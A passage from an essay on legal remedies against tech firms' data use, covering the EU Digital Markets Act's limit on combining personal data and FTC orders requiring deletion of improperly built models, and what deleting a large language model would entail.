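Article 5(2) of the same Act, by contrast, bars a gatekeeper from combining personal data from one of its main platforms with personal data from its other services, or using it across them, unless the user agrees. The gatekeeper must still offer users who refuse an equivalent but less personalised service. In April 2025 the Commission fined Meta €200 million for making Facebook and Instagram users choose between letting it combine their data for advertising and paying for a subscription.

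This remedy targets the domino effect that Prüfer and Schottmüller describe. It also gives users a real choice and limits how much one company can piece together about a person. It doesn't help rivals directly, though the gatekeeper may have less of an advantage over them in a new market. Users lose some of the benefits of combined data, such as a chatbot that already knows which restaurants they have looked up on a map.

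The rule covers only personal data, so it does much less to address the objections that would remain even if the data were perfectly anonymous. It does not cover a properly anonymised table of which page people chose for each of a billion searches, and Google could use that table to improve Gemini without asking anyone. To close that gap, lawmakers would have to restrict the movement of all usage data between products. That would reduce Google's advantage, but it would also prevent the reuse of data that Mayer-Schoenberger wants to encourage.

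### Deleting data and the models built on it

The FTC has sometimes made companies delete both the data they collected improperly and the models they built with it, a remedy called *algorithmic disgorgement*. It ordered Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested Facebook profiles, to do this in 2019, two years before the Everalbum case. WW, formerly Weight Watchers, agreed in 2022 to destroy models built on data that its Kurbo app had collected from children without their parents' permission. The pharmacy chain Rite Aid agreed in 2023 to delete its facial-recognition images and the models it had made from them, after the system wrongly flagged customers as likely shoplifters.

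Of these remedies, deletion comes closest to answering the complaint that nobody can withdraw consent. Unlike a fine or an order to share data, it removes what the company gained from the data, including any abilities. But the FTC has used it in cases of deception, unfairness or the misuse of children's data, and it would not apply to a developer that collected text lawfully under terms that most people never read.

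None of these companies had built a large language model. If a judge ordered a leading developer to destroy one because of some of its training data, every other contributor's work on the model would be lost too, along with the products of thousands of customers. The developer could remove the disputed data and train again, which would take the richest firms months and might put a start-up out of business. Copies that others had made would also remain. Anyone who had already distilled the model, or downloaded its parameters if they were open, would keep much of what it had learned.
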